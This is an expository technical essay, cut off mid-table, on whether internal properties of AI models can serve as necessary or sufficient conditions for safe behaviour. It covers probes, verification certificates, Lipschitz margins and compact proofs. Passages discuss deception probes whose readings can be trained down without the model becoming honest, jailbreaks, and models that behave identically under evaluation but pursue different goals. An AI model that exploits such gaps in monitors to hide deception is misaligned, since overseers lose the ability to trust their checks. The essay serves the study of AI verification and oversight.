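# Internal properties of AI models as necessary or sufficient conditions for safe behaviour

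## Internal properties, behavioural claims and the logic that connects them

The internal properties of an AI model are facts about the numbers inside it: the weights, which are set during training, and the activations, which the model computes from those weights each time it receives an input. Its behaviour is its output. Safety is mostly a matter of behaviour, but a language model accepts far more inputs than anyone could test, so researchers also study its internal properties. Mechanistic interpretability is the study of the representations and computations within neural networks. The central question of *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a survey of the field, is whether understanding how models work makes them safer. Researchers in formal verification try to mathematically prove statements about a network's outputs from its weights.

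Work in both fields tends to end with a check that a model passes or fails. The meaning of the result depends on how the property being checked relates to safety. Some properties are necessary for safety, so a model that lacks them is unsafe. Others are sufficient, so any model that has them is safe. Many are neither, and readers can't tell from a pass alone which kind of property was checked.

### Layers, weights and activations

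A neural network computes its output in stages called layers. Write $f$ for the whole network and $f_1, \dots, f_L$ for its layers:

$$f(x) = f_L(\cdots f_2(f_1(x)) \cdots)$$

Each layer takes a vector (a list of numbers), mixes its entries according to the layer's weights, usually applies a simple nonlinear function, and passes the result on. The vector $h_k(x)$ that comes out of layer $k$ is the representation of the input $x$ at that layer. The readout from layer $k$, written $g_k$, is everything the model computes after that layer, so $f(x) = g_k(h_k(x))$. For an early layer, the readout is nearly the whole network.

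Language models fit this picture with some extra structure, which *The Misery of Mechanistic Interpretability* (Ladner and Althoff, 2026) describes. The model splits the text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and gives each token a vector. A stack of blocks then updates these vectors. Within each block, an attention sublayer moves information between tokens, then a multi-layer perceptron sublayer transforms each token's vector separately. Both sublayers add their results to a running total called the residual stream. A final decoding layer uses this total to predict the next token. The representation at layer $k$ is the residual stream after block $k$, and the readout is the remaining blocks and the decoding layer.

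A property of the weights, such as "no weight in layer 3 exceeds 2", is true or false of the model whatever the input. A property of the activations, such as "unit 512 in layer 3 is above zero", belongs to a single run and may be true for one prompt and false for another. Adding "on every input in the set $D$" makes it a property of the model, but running the model on a sample of inputs then can't establish it unless $D$ is small enough to test every input in it.

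A probe is a small classifier that a researcher trains to detect a concept, such as deception, from the activations at some layer of a model. The simplest kind takes a weighted sum of the activations and compares it with a threshold. Each result applies to a single run of the model. If a probe stays below its threshold on a thousand prompts, the results cover only those thousand runs, even if every one of them is correct.

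### What a behavioural claim is

A behavioural claim is a statement about a model's outputs over a stated set of inputs:

$$\text{for all } x \in D: \ \varphi(x, f(x)) \text{ is true}$$

Here $\varphi$ is the specification, the exact rule for which outputs count as safe on which inputs. *On the Formal Limits of Alignment Verification* (Agarwal, 2026) defines the problem of verifying alignment in this form. *No Soundness in the Real World* (Szász, Bánhelyi and Jelasity, 2025) covers a narrower case, the robustness of a classifier. There $D$ is the set of all inputs within a small distance of a given input, and $\varphi$ requires the network to give all of them the same label.

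The formula contains no term for weights or activations, so if two networks give the same outputs everywhere on $D$, every behavioural claim over $D$ has the same truth value for both, however different their internals are. A behavioural claim is also only as definite as $D$ and $\varphi$. "The model never helps with weapons" is not yet a behavioural claim in this sense, because it doesn't specify which inputs count or what counts as help. Agarwal doubts that anyone can write down a full $\varphi$ for alignment, because aligned behaviour depends on human values, which resist complete formalisation. That may well be right, and it is a reason to state narrower claims for which someone can write down $\varphi$.

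### Necessary and sufficient conditions

For a given class of models and a given behavioural claim, we can call a model safe if the claim is true of it. An internal property $P$ is necessary for safety if every safe model in the class has $P$, and sufficient if every model in the class that has $P$ is safe. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Necessary and Sufficient Conditions* (2003) presents the standard theory, in which the two notions are converses, so $P$ is necessary for safety exactly when safety is sufficient for $P$.

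An internal property can be a necessary or a sufficient condition for safe behaviour, and a check can find it present or absent. Of the four inferences somebody might draw, two are valid. If a sufficient property is present, the model behaves safely, and if a necessary property is absent, it does not.

| | The model has $P$ (pass) | The model lacks $P$ (fail) |
|---|---|---|
| $P$ is necessary for safety | Nothing follows | The model is unsafe |
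| $P$ is sufficient for safety | The model is safe | Nothing follows |

The mistake in the first row is affirming the consequent, which is to reason that "safe models have $P$, this model has $P$, so this model is safe". The mistake in the second row, denying the antecedent, is to conclude that a model is unsafe because it fails a test that many safe models also fail. "Nothing follows" means that nothing follows deductively. Passing a test for a necessary condition may still make safety more probable, but how much more depends on how many unsafe models would also have passed, which the definition doesn't specify.

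The phrase "every model in the class" is needed to rule out absurd conditions. If "if" means only that the first part is never true while the second is false, then, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out, any truth is a necessary condition for every statement. If a safe model happens to have an even number of layers, the even number would then be necessary for its safety. Requiring the link to hold across a class of models rules this out, but trivial conditions remain. Having weights is necessary for the safety of any neural network, but no network will ever fail that check. A property that no model has is sufficient for anything, but no model will ever pass. A necessary condition is therefore useful only if some real models fail it, and a sufficient one only if some real models pass.

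### A worked example

Consider a system whose state is a pair of numbers, updated at each step by a fixed 2-by-2 matrix:

$$x(t+1) = A\,x(t)$$

This is a linear neural network that applies the same layer repeatedly. The entries of $A$ are the weights, and $x(t)$ is the representation after $t$ layers. Suppose the behavioural claim is that $x(t)$ decays to zero from every starting point. Three properties of $A$ are relevant to this claim.

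The norm of $A$, written $\|A\|$, is the largest factor by which $A$ can stretch a vector. For a linear map, it equals the Lipschitz constant, which is defined more generally as the largest factor by which a function can stretch the distance between two inputs. After $t$ steps, the state's length is at most $\|A\|^t$ times its initial length. A norm below 1 is therefore sufficient for the state to decay to zero, because this bound then shrinks to zero.

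The absolute value of $\det A$ is the factor by which $A$ multiplies areas. If the system decays to zero from every starting point, the powers $A^t$ go to the zero matrix, so their determinants go to zero. The determinant of $A^t$ is $(\det A)^t$, so $|\det A| < 1$ is a necessary condition for this decay.

The spectral radius of $A$ is the largest absolute value among its eigenvalues. An eigenvalue is the factor by which $A$ scales a vector whose direction it leaves unchanged. If some eigenvalue has absolute value 1 or more, a starting vector along its direction never shrinks to zero. This also holds for complex eigenvalues, which add a rotation. If all the eigenvalues have absolute value below 1, the powers of $A$ eventually go to zero, so a spectral radius below 1 is both necessary and sufficient for this. *Pseudospectra Introduction* notes that the powers can grow for a while first.

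Now take two particular matrices:

$$A = \begin{pmatrix} 0.5 & 10 \\ 0 & 0.5 \end{pmatrix}, \qquad B = \begin{pmatrix} 2 & 0 \\ 0 & 0.1 \end{pmatrix}$$

| | Norm | Determinant | Spectral radius | Does every start decay? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $A$ | about 10.02 | 0.25 | 0.5 | Yes |
| $B$ | 2 | 0.2 | 2 | No |

$A$ fails the norm check by a wide margin, but its state still decays. Starting from $(0, 1)$, the state goes to $(10, 0.5)$, then $(10, 0.25)$, $(7.5, 0.125)$ and $(5, 0.0625)$. After $t$ steps the first coordinate is $10t \times 0.5^{t-1}$, which shrinks towards zero because the repeated halving eventually more than offsets the growth in $t$. By step 20 the state's length is below 0.001. $B$ passes the determinant check because its determinant is $2 \times 0.1 = 0.2$, but a state that starts at $(1, 0)$ grows to length 1,024 after ten steps.

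The norm and determinant columns show that both matrices fail the norm check and pass the determinant check, so those two results alone can't distinguish the system that decays from the one that blows up. Watching a single run could also mislead. From $(0, 1)$, the state under $B$ shrinks tenfold at every step, and the activations in that run give no sign of what happens from $(1, 0)$.

### The same matrix under another specification

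If the specification changes to require that a state that starts with length 1 never exceed length 5, the same matrix $A$ violates it on the first step, because it takes $(0, 1)$ to $(10, 0.5)$.

A spectral radius below 1 was both necessary and sufficient for decay, but it is neither for the new claim. $A$ shows that it isn't sufficient, and the identity matrix shows that it isn't necessary, because its spectral radius is exactly 1 and it leaves every start where it is. The identity matrix also has determinant 1, so a determinant below 1 is no longer necessary either. A norm below 1 is still sufficient. A norm of at most 5 is now necessary, because with a larger norm some start of length 1 exceeds the ceiling after a single step. Although $A$'s norm of 10.02 proved nothing about decay, it does prove that $A$ breaks the rule.

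A norm between 1 and 5 does not settle the question. Replacing the 10 in $A$ with 3 gives a norm of about 3.1, and no state that starts with length 1 ever exceeds that length. If both entries of 0.5 are then raised to 0.9, the norm rises only to about 3.2, but the state that starts at $(0, 1)$ reaches a length of more than 11 by the ninth step.

It is well known in the study of dynamical systems that a system can grow before it decays. Saiprasad, Troude and Sornette (2026), in *Inferring Non-Normal Amplification Geometry from Multivariate Time Series*, give a continuous-time example whose eigenvalues are −1 and −2 regardless of the strength $\alpha$ of the coupling between its two coordinates. Starting from $(0, 1)$, the first coordinate rises to $\alpha/4$ before it decays, so it peaks at 10 when $\alpha = 40$. Since $\alpha$ can be arbitrarily large, no test based only on the eigenvalues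 can guarantee an upper bound on the peak. More generally, *Spectral Methods in Complex Systems* (2025) concludes from the Kreiss matrix theorem that the powers of a matrix can become arbitrarily large even when its spectral radius is below 1. The spectral radius determines whether the powers eventually decay, but a different internal quantity, the Kreiss constant, controls their peak, up to a factor that depends only on the dimension.

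A condition is necessary or sufficient only relative to a specification. A correct proof of decay does not rule out overshoot, which may be what an engineer is worried about. *When Certificates Fail* (2026) reports the same problem in neural-interface models, where a mathematically valid certificate can fail to certify the property of the task that users care about. It addresses this by pairing certificates with adversarial tests of the task itself.

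### Sound checks, complete checks and certificates

A check is a procedure that tests for an internal property and returns pass or fail. It is sound for a claim if it passes only models for which the claim is true, and complete if it passes every model for which the claim is true. Szász and colleagues define the terms this way for verifiers, and *FAME* (2026), on formal explanations of neural networks, describes soundness as the absence of false positives and completeness as the absence of false negatives. Not all papers use the terms this way. The introduction to Agarwal's paper uses "soundness" to cover both properties, while its later formal definitions put completeness under "generality".

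A check that measures its property without error is sound if the property is sufficient for the claim and complete if the property is necessary. For the claim of decay, the norm check is sound but incomplete, since it rejects $A$. The determinant check is complete but unsound, since it accepts $B$.

Measurement error can make a check unsound even when the property it tests for is sufficient. Suppose a program estimates a matrix's norm by trying a few hundred random vectors and keeping the largest stretch. The estimate can be lower than the true norm, so the program might pass a matrix that lengthens some vectors, although a true norm below 1 would rule that out.

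A sound but incomplete check ought to return "unknown" when it can't prove a claim, and many verifiers do. *FAME* explains how this happens in abstract interpretation, a method that computes bounds guaranteed to contain every value the network could produce. If the claim holds for everything within the bounds, it holds for the network. If the bounds are too loose, the claim may still be true, but the verifier can't prove it. By contrast, Szász and colleagues observe that a search for adversarial inputs is complete but unsound if it runs on the implementation in actual use and returns "true" whenever it finds no violation. Such a search always returns "true" when the claim holds, but it may also return "true" because it missed a violation.

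A certificate is a passed check together with the argument and assumptions that lead from it to a behavioural claim. For a matrix with norm 0.9, the passed check is the computed norm and the argument is the shrinking bound. The assumptions are that the real system follows $x(t+1) = A\,x(t)$ and that the computer running it does the arithmetic accurately enough. These are bridging assumptions, premises that the claim needs but the check hasn't established. Even those that seem pedantic can fail. Szász and colleagues prove that a verifier that is sound for a network computed in exact real numbers can be unsound for the same network run in a machine's rounded arithmetic.

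A check that examines a substitute for the model relies on another bridging assumption, that the substitute is faithful. Dense activations are hard to interpret, so researchers often train a second network to re-express them as a short list of features with human-readable labels, and then inspect those features. Faithfulness is how closely this description matches the computation it is meant to describe. Ladner and Althoff imagine an extreme failure in which the substitute's "safe" features are active for every input. Those features would get a perfect score for stability, even though the model itself might be unsafe.

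### Necessary properties and necessary evidence

Two claims about the inside of a model are often confused. The first is that some internal property is necessary for safety, so every safe model has it. The second is that internal evidence is necessary for justified belief that a model is safe, so observing its outputs is never enough. Debates over whether developers should have to produce internal evidence are about the second claim, which concerns what people can know about models rather than the models themselves.

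The claim that a model must have some internal property to be safe doesn't imply that we must examine its internals to know it is safe, nor does the second claim imply the first. If a deterministic controller accepts only 200 different inputs, an engineer can run them all, compare each output with the rule, and be fully justified in calling the controller safe without examining its internals. Some internal properties are still necessary for its safety, since the readout from any layer has to turn those 200 representations into permitted outputs. A language model has more possible inputs than anyone could test, so perhaps only internal evidence could rule out bad behaviour on some rare trigger. It wouldn't follow that safe models share any informative internal property, because each might meet a different sufficient condition for safety.

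The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy distinguishes between a reason why something is so and a reason for thinking that it is. Suppose seminars are good whenever Lambert attends. His contributions might make them good, or he might just be good at choosing which to attend. If he just chooses well, his presence is a reason for thinking the seminar will be good but not a reason why it is, and bringing him to a dull seminar won't improve it. A norm below 1 is a reason why a linear system decays, while a low reading from a deception probe is at best a reason for thinking that a model is honest. Training the model until the reading drops may therefore not make it more honest.

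Agarwal's paper shows how easily the two claims are confused. It argues that two systems can give identical outputs on every evaluation and still pursue different goals, which lead them to behave differently once conditions change. This is right as a point about evidence, since a finite set of tests doesn't establish what happens elsewhere. But the paper's first theorem makes the stronger claim that two models with the same outputs on every possible input can differ in whether they are aligned. The paper supports this partly with game-playing agents that trained on levels where a coin always lay at the far end, and that learned to run to the end instead of to the coin. Such an agent behaves like a coin-seeking one on the training levels but differently on others, so the two do not have the same outputs on every input. Two models that did would be either both safe or both unsafe under any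 behavioural claim. The theorem can hold only if alignment depends on something besides outputs, but the paper itself requires alignment to depend on what a system computes and not on how its parameters are arranged. The theorem as stated therefore fails, though the argument about evidence still holds.

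## Checks whose failure shows danger

A proof that an internal property is necessary for safety shows either that any model meeting the specification has the property, or that any model without the property violates the specification. Either way, the proof has to cover every model in the class, including models nobody has built yet, and one safe model without the property refutes the claim.

Finding the property in every safe model studied so far is much weaker evidence that safety requires it. In *Language Models are Injective and Hence Invertible*, Nikolaou, Mencattini and colleagues (2025) compared about five billion pairs of prompts and never found two with the same representation at the last token, in any model or layer they tested. Any safe models in that sample therefore gave distinct prompts distinct representations, but this property isn't necessary for safety. They point out that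 anyone can break it by giving two vocabulary items the same embedding (the vector the model starts from for each token). Doing this for "grey" and "gray" would make the model treat both spellings alike without making it less safe.

A correlation with safety can also reflect something else. von Strauss (2025), in *Transformer Injectivity & Geometric Robustness*, measured how far apart models from the LLaMA-3 and Qwen families place different prompts. After rescaling, the results clustered tightly within each family and differed between the two by a roughly constant offset. If a study's safe models came mostly from one family and its unsafe models mostly from the other, a threshold on this distance would separate them well, but only because it distinguished the families.

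### Requests a model cannot tell apart

Suppose the specification requires a model to answer "How do I get into my locked car?" and to refuse "How do I get into my neighbour's car?". Call the two requests $x_1$ and $x_2$, and suppose the model gives them the same representation, $h(x_1) = h(x_2)$. Since the output is $f(x) = g(h(x))$, where $g$ is the readout,

$$f(x_1) = g(h(x_1)) = g(h(x_2)) = f(x_2)$$

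The model can't refuse one input and answer the other, so it violates the specification. This proof holds for any model in which all information about the input reaches the output through $h$, whatever the architecture or training.

*What Lies Beyond Perception* (Mahran, October 2026) gives the general form. Mahran groups an agent's possible inputs into cells, putting two inputs in the same cell if the agent can't tell them apart. His lemma is that anything the agent computes from what it perceives, including its behaviour, is the same for every input in a cell. So if two inputs share a cell and no single response is correct for both, the agent gets at least one of them wrong, which makes telling them apart necessary for competence. But if the specification also allows the model to ask "Whose car is it?" in both cases, that reply is correct for both, and the merged representation doesn't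 show that the model will fail.

Discrimination is not sufficient for competence. Mahran gives the example of a system that copies its input back. It distinguishes every input from every other but may be no good at any task. Something similar happens in language models under jailbreaks, prompts designed to get around a model's refusals. *Representation Engineering* (2023) found that readings of a model's activations still distinguished harmful instructions from harmless ones with over 90% accuracy under jailbreaks, so the models that complied did so despite the difference in their activations.

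Most language models generate their replies partly at random, which weakens the conclusion only slightly. If two requests have the same representation, the model refuses each with the same probability $p$. If the draws are independent, it refuses the harmful request and answers the harmless one with probability at most $p(1-p)$, which never exceeds 1/4. Mahran proves that if each request is tried $n$ times, the chance of getting every reply right is at most $4^{-n}$, or less than one in a million for ten tries.

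### Which activations carry all the information

The argument fails if information can reach the output without passing through $h$. In a transformer, the vector at each token position depends only on the tokens up to and including that one (*Recovering Input Text from Hidden States*, 2026). Both car requests begin with "How do I get into my", so in any such model they produce identical activations at the word "my" in every layer. A check for merged representations at that position would therefore fail every such model, including safe ones.

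The activations at all positions in a layer together carry everything the model needs to predict the next token. In an intermediate layer, the activations at the last position alone may not. Von Strauss notes that only the last position has access to the whole prompt, but later attention sublayers can still bring in information from the other positions. Two prompts might therefore have the same activations at the last position in layer 10 and still get different predictions. After the final block there is no attention left, and *Understanding the Failure Modes of Transformers* (2025) describes the last token as solely responsible for generating the next one.

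| Where the activations for two prompts agree | What follows for the next token |
|---|---|
| Every position, at any one layer | Same prediction |
| Last position, after the final block | Same prediction |
| Last position, at an earlier layer | Nothing |
| An earlier position, at any layer | Nothing |

A model generates a reply one token at a time, appending each new token to its input and running again. In each new run, the early layers at the new position use the prompt's early-layer activations, which may differ between two prompts even if their later activations matched. A proof about whole replies therefore has to establish the match again at each step, for the longer input.

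The system around the model may add other routes to safe behaviour. If a separate filter reads the raw text and blocks the request about the neighbour's car, the deployed system handles both requests correctly even though the model can't distinguish them. Mahran allows either the model alone or the whole system to count as the agent, but the choice determines what a failed check refutes.

### How often representations merge

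In an idealised transformer, two different prompts almost never have exactly the same last-token representation. Nikolaou and colleagues prove this by treating the distance between the two representations as a function of the weights. The function is real-analytic (a strong form of smoothness), so it is zero either for all weights or only on a set of weights with zero volume. They rule out the first case by constructing weights that separate the two prompts. Randomly chosen initial weights therefore fall outside the zero-volume set with probability one, and gradient descent doesn't move them into it. *Verbalizing Subliminal Learning Effects Using Text Optimization* (2026) sketches an extension of the result from representations to output probabilities.

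So in theory nearly every model passes the exact check, but the theorem puts no lower limit on the distance. A model that refuses one car request with probability 0.5 and the other with probability 0.500001 distinguishes them, but the difference is too small to be useful.

Real models also round their numbers. Von Strauss found no merged representations at full precision or with activations rounded to 8 bits, but found a modest number with activations rounded to 4 bits, mostly in deeper layers. Nikolaou and colleagues found none when they rounded the weights to 4 bits instead. Both results can hold because coarse weights can still produce finely varying activations, whereas rounding the activations merges nearby ones directly.

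Some prompts bring representations close together even without coarse rounding. *Transformers need glasses!* (Barbero, Banino and colleagues, 2024) proves that repeating a sequence's last token changes the final representation by an amount that shrinks towards zero as the sequence grows, provided that information about position fades with distance. In Gemma 7B, an open model from Google, the difference for strings of ones was near machine precision at a length of around 50. Once the representations with and without the extra one round to the same numbers, the model has to give the same count for both strings, so one count is wrong. Adding a comma after every third digit kept the representations apart.

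*Why do LLMs attend to the first token?* (2025) connects this collapse to a wider tendency of transformers to mix information too much as they get deeper and read longer texts. By contrast, Nikolaou and colleagues found that the smallest distances in GPT-2 rose at short prompt lengths and then levelled off. The results probably differ because Nikolaou and colleagues sampled from ordinary text and code, while Barbero and colleagues built pairs to be hard to separate. A check that samples ordinary prompts could easily miss such pairs.

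### A minimum distance

Since exact merging is so rare, a useful check needs to say how far apart two representations must be. Suppose the readout produces a refusal score, and the specification requires a score of at least 1 on the harmful request and at most 0 on the harmless one. The two scores must then differ by at least $m = 1$. If the readout has Lipschitz constant $L$, it can stretch the distance between two representations by at most a factor of $L$, so

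$$m \le |g(h(x_1)) - g(h(x_2))| \le L\,\|h(x_1) - h(x_2)\|$$

Dividing by $L$ gives the necessary condition:

$$\|h(x_1) - h(x_2)\| \ge \frac{m}{L}$$

With $m = 1$ and $L = 4$, the representations must be at least 0.25 apart. If they are only 0.2 apart, the scores differ by at most 0.8 and the model violates the specification. Mahran leaves open whether his results extend to agents that nearly confuse two inputs. The inequality is one such extension when $L$ is known.

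Passing the check still proves little, because the readout may ignore the difference between two representations. Suppose a representation is a pair of numbers, and the readout multiplies the first by 4 and ignores the second, so that $L = 4$. The representations $(0, 0)$ and $(0, 10)$ are forty times as far apart as the condition requires, yet the readout gives both a score of 0.

$L$ is hard to find in practice. Standard self-attention has no finite Lipschitz constant over all inputs because, as *Lipschitz Continuity in Deep Learning* (2026) explains, its bound grows with sequence length and input size. *Memory Limitations of Prompt Tuning in Transformers* (2025) notes that all existing upper bounds therefore restrict the inputs to a bounded set. Using a check based on $m/L$ requires stating that set and confirming that both representations lie inside it.

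The exact constant is also hard to compute, so researchers use upper bounds. If $L$ is too large, the required distance is too small, so the check misses some violations but never flags a model that meets the specification. An underestimate of $L$ would produce false alarms.

However, the check may rule out almost nothing. Newhouse, Hess and colleagues (2025), in *Training Transformers with Enforced Lipschitz Bounds*, modified the transformer so that a global bound exists and then kept it low during training. With a bound below 10, which would make the required distance at least 0.1 for $m = 1$, their 145-million-parameter model predicted 21% of tokens correctly on internet text, compared with 39.4% for an ordinary model. To match the ordinary model, they had to let the bound rise to $10^{264}$, which reduces the required distance to $10^{-264}$. The smallest positive number in the common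 32-bit format is about $10^{-45}$, so any two different representations in that format would pass, and the graded check would be no stronger than the exact one.

That bound covers the whole network, whereas a bound for a readout that starts at a late layer would cover fewer layers. Newhouse and colleagues also found that their model operated far from the worst case. Its largest activation on one batch of text was 160, compared with 148,480 in the ordinary model. The true constant may well be far smaller than the bound, but a check can't use a smaller value until somebody proves that it holds.

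### The model that refuses everything

A model that replies "I can't help with that" to every request never helps anyone break into a car. It can use the same representation for every input, so separation is not necessary for harmlessness. Separation becomes necessary only when the specification also requires the model to be useful, here by answering the owner of the locked car.

*Improving Large Language Model Safety with Contrastive Representation Learning* (2025) contains both kinds of specification. Its stated objective is to minimise the probability of a harmful reply to any input. The always-refusing model and a model that outputs gibberish both achieve this perfectly, because the paper's definition of a harmful reply requires it to be correct and informative. The paper also describes the intended model, which "breaks" on harmful prompts but works as expected on benign ones. Only this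 second specification rules out the always-refusing model and makes separation necessary.

A failed separation check therefore shows that the model is either unsafe or unhelpful on that pair of requests. Running the harmless request can show which. If the representations are identical and the model answers the owner, it will answer the thief too. In the graded version, if the representations are 0.2 apart and $L = 4$, the two scores differ by at most 0.8. If the harmless request then scores 0, the harmful one scores at most 0.8, which is below the 1 that the specification requires.

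### When a failed check counts as proof

A failed check is conclusive only if the measurement error is smaller than the shortfall. Suppose two representations must be at least 0.25 apart and the measured distance is 0.20, a shortfall of 0.05. If each measured representation may be off by up to $e$, the distance between them may be off by up to $2e$, so $e$ must be below 0.025. With an error of 0.04 in each, the true distance could be 0.28, and the model might be safe.

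Nikolaou and colleagues give a similar condition for their algorithm SIPIT, which reconstructs a prompt from its activations by trying candidate tokens one position at a time. SIPIT is guaranteed to succeed if the error at each position is less than half the smallest distance between the candidates' activations.

The check must also measure the right thing. Two requests can get the same score from a probe even if their representations differ, because the score may not reflect a difference that the readout uses. A low average separation over many requests doesn't establish a violation either, since a violation requires a particular pair that is too close. If the deployed model rounds its activations to 4 bits, the check should run on that version, because two representations that differ at full precision may be identical after rounding.

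The best confirmation of a failed check is a concrete input on which the model misbehaves. Anyone can test the model on that input without trusting the bound on $L$ or the choice of layer, and the check identifies the two requests to try. If the model handles both correctly, the measurement or one of the check's assumptions is wrong.

Barbero and colleagues looked for such failures by asking Gemini 1.5, then a leading Google model, for the last digit of a string of ones that ended in a zero. It began to answer "one" when the string was only about 300 digits long. The theory of collapsing representations would predict these errors. However, the team measured the collapse itself in Gemma 7B, so the internal evidence and the wrong answers come from different models.

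## Checks whose success guarantees a behaviour

A sound check can prove a claim about infinitely many inputs without running the model on each of them. For a set of inputs $D$, it computes a region $R$ that is certain to contain every output the network $f$ could give on $D$. If $S$ is the set of outputs that the specification allows, the check passes when $R$ lies inside $S$:

$$f(D) \subseteq R \subseteq S$$

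A theorem about the method establishes the first inclusion, and the computer tests the second. If $R$ is too loose, the second inclusion can fail even for a safe network.

### Interval propagation

The simplest way to compute $R$ is interval propagation. It replaces every number in the network with an interval that contains it, then carries the intervals through the layers. For example, subtracting $[c, d]$ from $[a, b]$ gives $[a - d,\ b - c]$, the range of possible differences.

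Take the function $f(x) = \text{relu}(x) - \text{relu}(x)$ for $x$ in $[-1, 1]$, where relu replaces negative numbers with zero and leaves others alone. Its output is always 0. Interval propagation gives $[0, 1]$ for each relu, and their difference is

$$[0, 1] - [0, 1] = [0 - 1,\ 1 - 0] = [-1, 1]$$

The claim "$f$ is at most 0.5" is true, but the check fails to prove it because the interval reaches 1. An output of 1 would need the first relu to equal 1 and the second to equal 0, which is impossible because both have the same input. Interval propagation can't rule this out because it tracks only the range of each number, not how the numbers depend on each other.

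The function $\text{relu}(x) - \text{relu}(-x)$, which equals $x$, has the same intervals but violates the specification, for instance at $x = 1$. A failed sufficient check is therefore not evidence of danger by itself, because here the check fails both for this function and for one that is always 0.

Splitting the inputs into smaller pieces can let the check prove the true claim. On $[-1, 0]$ both relus are 0, and on $[0, 0.5]$ and $[0.5, 1]$ the difference lies in $[-0.5, 0.5]$, so three pieces are enough. But the number of pieces grows very quickly with the number of coordinates. A representation in the smallest GPT-2 model has 768 coordinates, and splitting the range of each in half gives $2^{768}$ pieces.

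The alternative is to keep some of the dependencies, as Zhang, Huang and colleagues (2026) do for attention weights in *Certified Mechanistic Interpretability*. Attention weights are the shares in which an attention head mixes information from different tokens. Suppose three tokens have shares in $[0.5, 0.7]$, $[0.3, 0.5]$ and $[0.2, 0.4]$, and we want to prove that the first token always gets more than the second. The intervals alone can't prove this, since both shares could be 0.5. But the shares must add up to 1, and the lower ends already do. The only possible shares are therefore 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2, so the first token gets 0.2 more than the second.

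Even with these refinements, many cases remain undecided in larger models. On GPT-2 medium, which has 355 million parameters, Zhang and colleagues certified 41.1% of cases, taking about 45 minutes per sample. A search for perturbations that would break the claim found them in 9.1% of cases, so the claim is false there. Roughly half of the cases have neither a proof nor a counterexample.

When a verifier can't prove a claim, running an attack as well is probably the best way to find out why. If the attack finds a violation, the claim is false. Otherwise, the verifier's bound may just be loose. Ladner and Althoff used this comparison when their certified bound on the mismatch between GPT-2 and an interpretable stand-in grew in later layers. The worst mismatch their attacks found grew too, so a loose bound couldn't fully explain the increase.

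For their results across several layers, Zhang and colleagues estimate one error term by sampling and multiply it by a safety factor of 1.5 or 2, because the bound they can prove is much looser. They call all their certified results sound, but that seems too strong for the multi-layer ones, since sampling can underestimate the worst case by more than the safety factor covers. They searched for counterexamples in 450 tests and found none.

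### The margin certificate

Suppose a model refuses a request because its score for refusing exceeds its score for complying by 2. Write $\Delta(h)$ for this gap at the representation $h$, and suppose the gap has Lipschitz constant 8. Changing the representation by $\delta$ then changes the gap by at most $8\|\delta\|$, so

$$\Delta(h + \delta) \ge 2 - 8\|\delta\|$$

The right-hand side is positive whenever $\|\delta\| < 2/8 = 0.25$. No change smaller than 0.25 in the representation can flip the decision.

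If the constant is an overestimate, the certificate is still valid but guarantees a smaller distance. Using 16 instead of 8 reduces that distance to 0.125, and a bound as large as the one Newhouse and colleagues had to accept to match an ordinary model reduces it to practically zero. An underestimate is worse because it makes the check unsound.

The certificate covers only representations within a distance of 0.25, and rewording a request may well move its representation further than that. Some certified regions are too small to contain any other prompt. Zhang and colleagues perturb the vectors that represent the input tokens and calculate that their perturbations of 0.001 to 0.002 are only 3–7% of the distance to the nearest single-token swap.

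The certificate also doesn't establish whether refusing was right. If the request came from the owner of a locked car, it proves that the model will keep refusing wrongly throughout the region.

The constant is easiest to find when only a linear layer remains after $h$. Somani (2026), in *Towards Verifiable Transformers*, works out this case. Each candidate token $t$ has the score $u_t \cdot h + b_t$, where the vector $u_t$ and the number $b_t$ are weights. If every coordinate of $h$ may shift by up to $\varepsilon$, the lead of the chosen token $y$ over $t$ can shrink by as much as $\varepsilon \|u_y - u_t\|_1$, where $\|\cdot\|_1$ adds up the absolute values of the entries. The decision is therefore safe against $t$ for all shifts below

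$$\rho = \frac{\text{lead of } y \text{ over } t}{\|u_y - u_t\|_1}$$

With a lead of 2 and $u_y - u_t = (3, -1)$, this gives $2/4 = 0.5$. The limit is exact, since lowering the first coordinate by 0.5 and raising the second by 0.5 reduces the lead to 0.

Somani applied the formula to a model the size of GPT-2 small, on 1,280 prompts where the model has to close a quotation with the correct single or double mark. The smallest safe shift was 0.01515, above the target of 0.01. To get this result, Somani removed the model's normalisation layers, replaced attention heads with short symbolic programs, and cut the circuit under test down to three connections. Somani makes clear that the proof covers this rebuilt circuit, not the original model. Running the 1,280 prompts would also show which mark the circuit picks on each, so the formula adds coverage of the continuous range of shifts around each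 prompt.

In a smaller experiment in the same paper, a sound check rejected good behaviour. Somani trained a model of about 8,000 parameters whose normalisation layer is made of linear pieces. The proof method worked only if a perturbation stayed within one piece, and half of the 128 inputs lay too close to a boundary between pieces. The verifier returned "unknown" at every perturbation size from 0.001 to 0.01, although Somani found no perturbation that changed a decision. A version trained without normalisation passed at every size.

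### Compact proofs

Most verifiers use a network's architecture but not what the network has learned. Gross, Agrawal and colleagues (2024) tried to get guarantees that take less compute by first working out how a particular model does its task, in *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability*.

Their models are transformers with one attention head and no multi-layer perceptron (MLP). Each model reads four whole numbers between 0 and 63 and must output the largest. There are $64^4$ possible sequences (about 16.8 million), few enough to test a model on all of them and measure its true accuracy. The team trained 151 models from different random starting weights, and the average accuracy across them was 99.92%.

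The behavioural claim is a lower bound on accuracy over all sequences. Its proof consists of a program that computes a number from the model's weights and a mathematical argument that this number never exceeds the true accuracy for any weights. Gross and colleagues measure the length of a proof by how many arithmetic operations the program needs.

The explanation of the model guides the design of the program. The team inspected the weights and found that the attention head gives each number about 3.4 times as much attention as the next smaller one, then copies whatever it attends to. The order of the numbers hardly matters, and neither does the last number in the sequence, which is the one the head attends from. As a result, the table of attention scores for all pairs of numbers is close to rank one, meaning it is nearly the product of one column and one row.

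The team wrote 102 proof strategies that use this explanation to different degrees. The brute-force proof runs the model on every sequence without using the explanation. The "cubic" proof relies on a theorem that if a model is right on certain related sequences with at most three different numbers, it is also right on the full sequence. This makes the number of cases grow with the cube of the vocabulary size instead of its fourth power. The "sub-cubic" proofs also group all numbers well below the maximum and assume the worst case for them.

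| Proof strategy | Operations (approx.) | Average accuracy guaranteed |
|---|---|---|
| Brute force | $2^{47}$ | 99.92% |
| Cubic | $2^{25}$ | 95.3% |
| Sub-cubic | $2^{21}$ | 70.2% |
| Sub-cubic, without the averaging trick | $2^{21}$ | 34.9% |
| Quadratic approximations of the attention scores and the direct path | $2^{21}$ | 28.3% |

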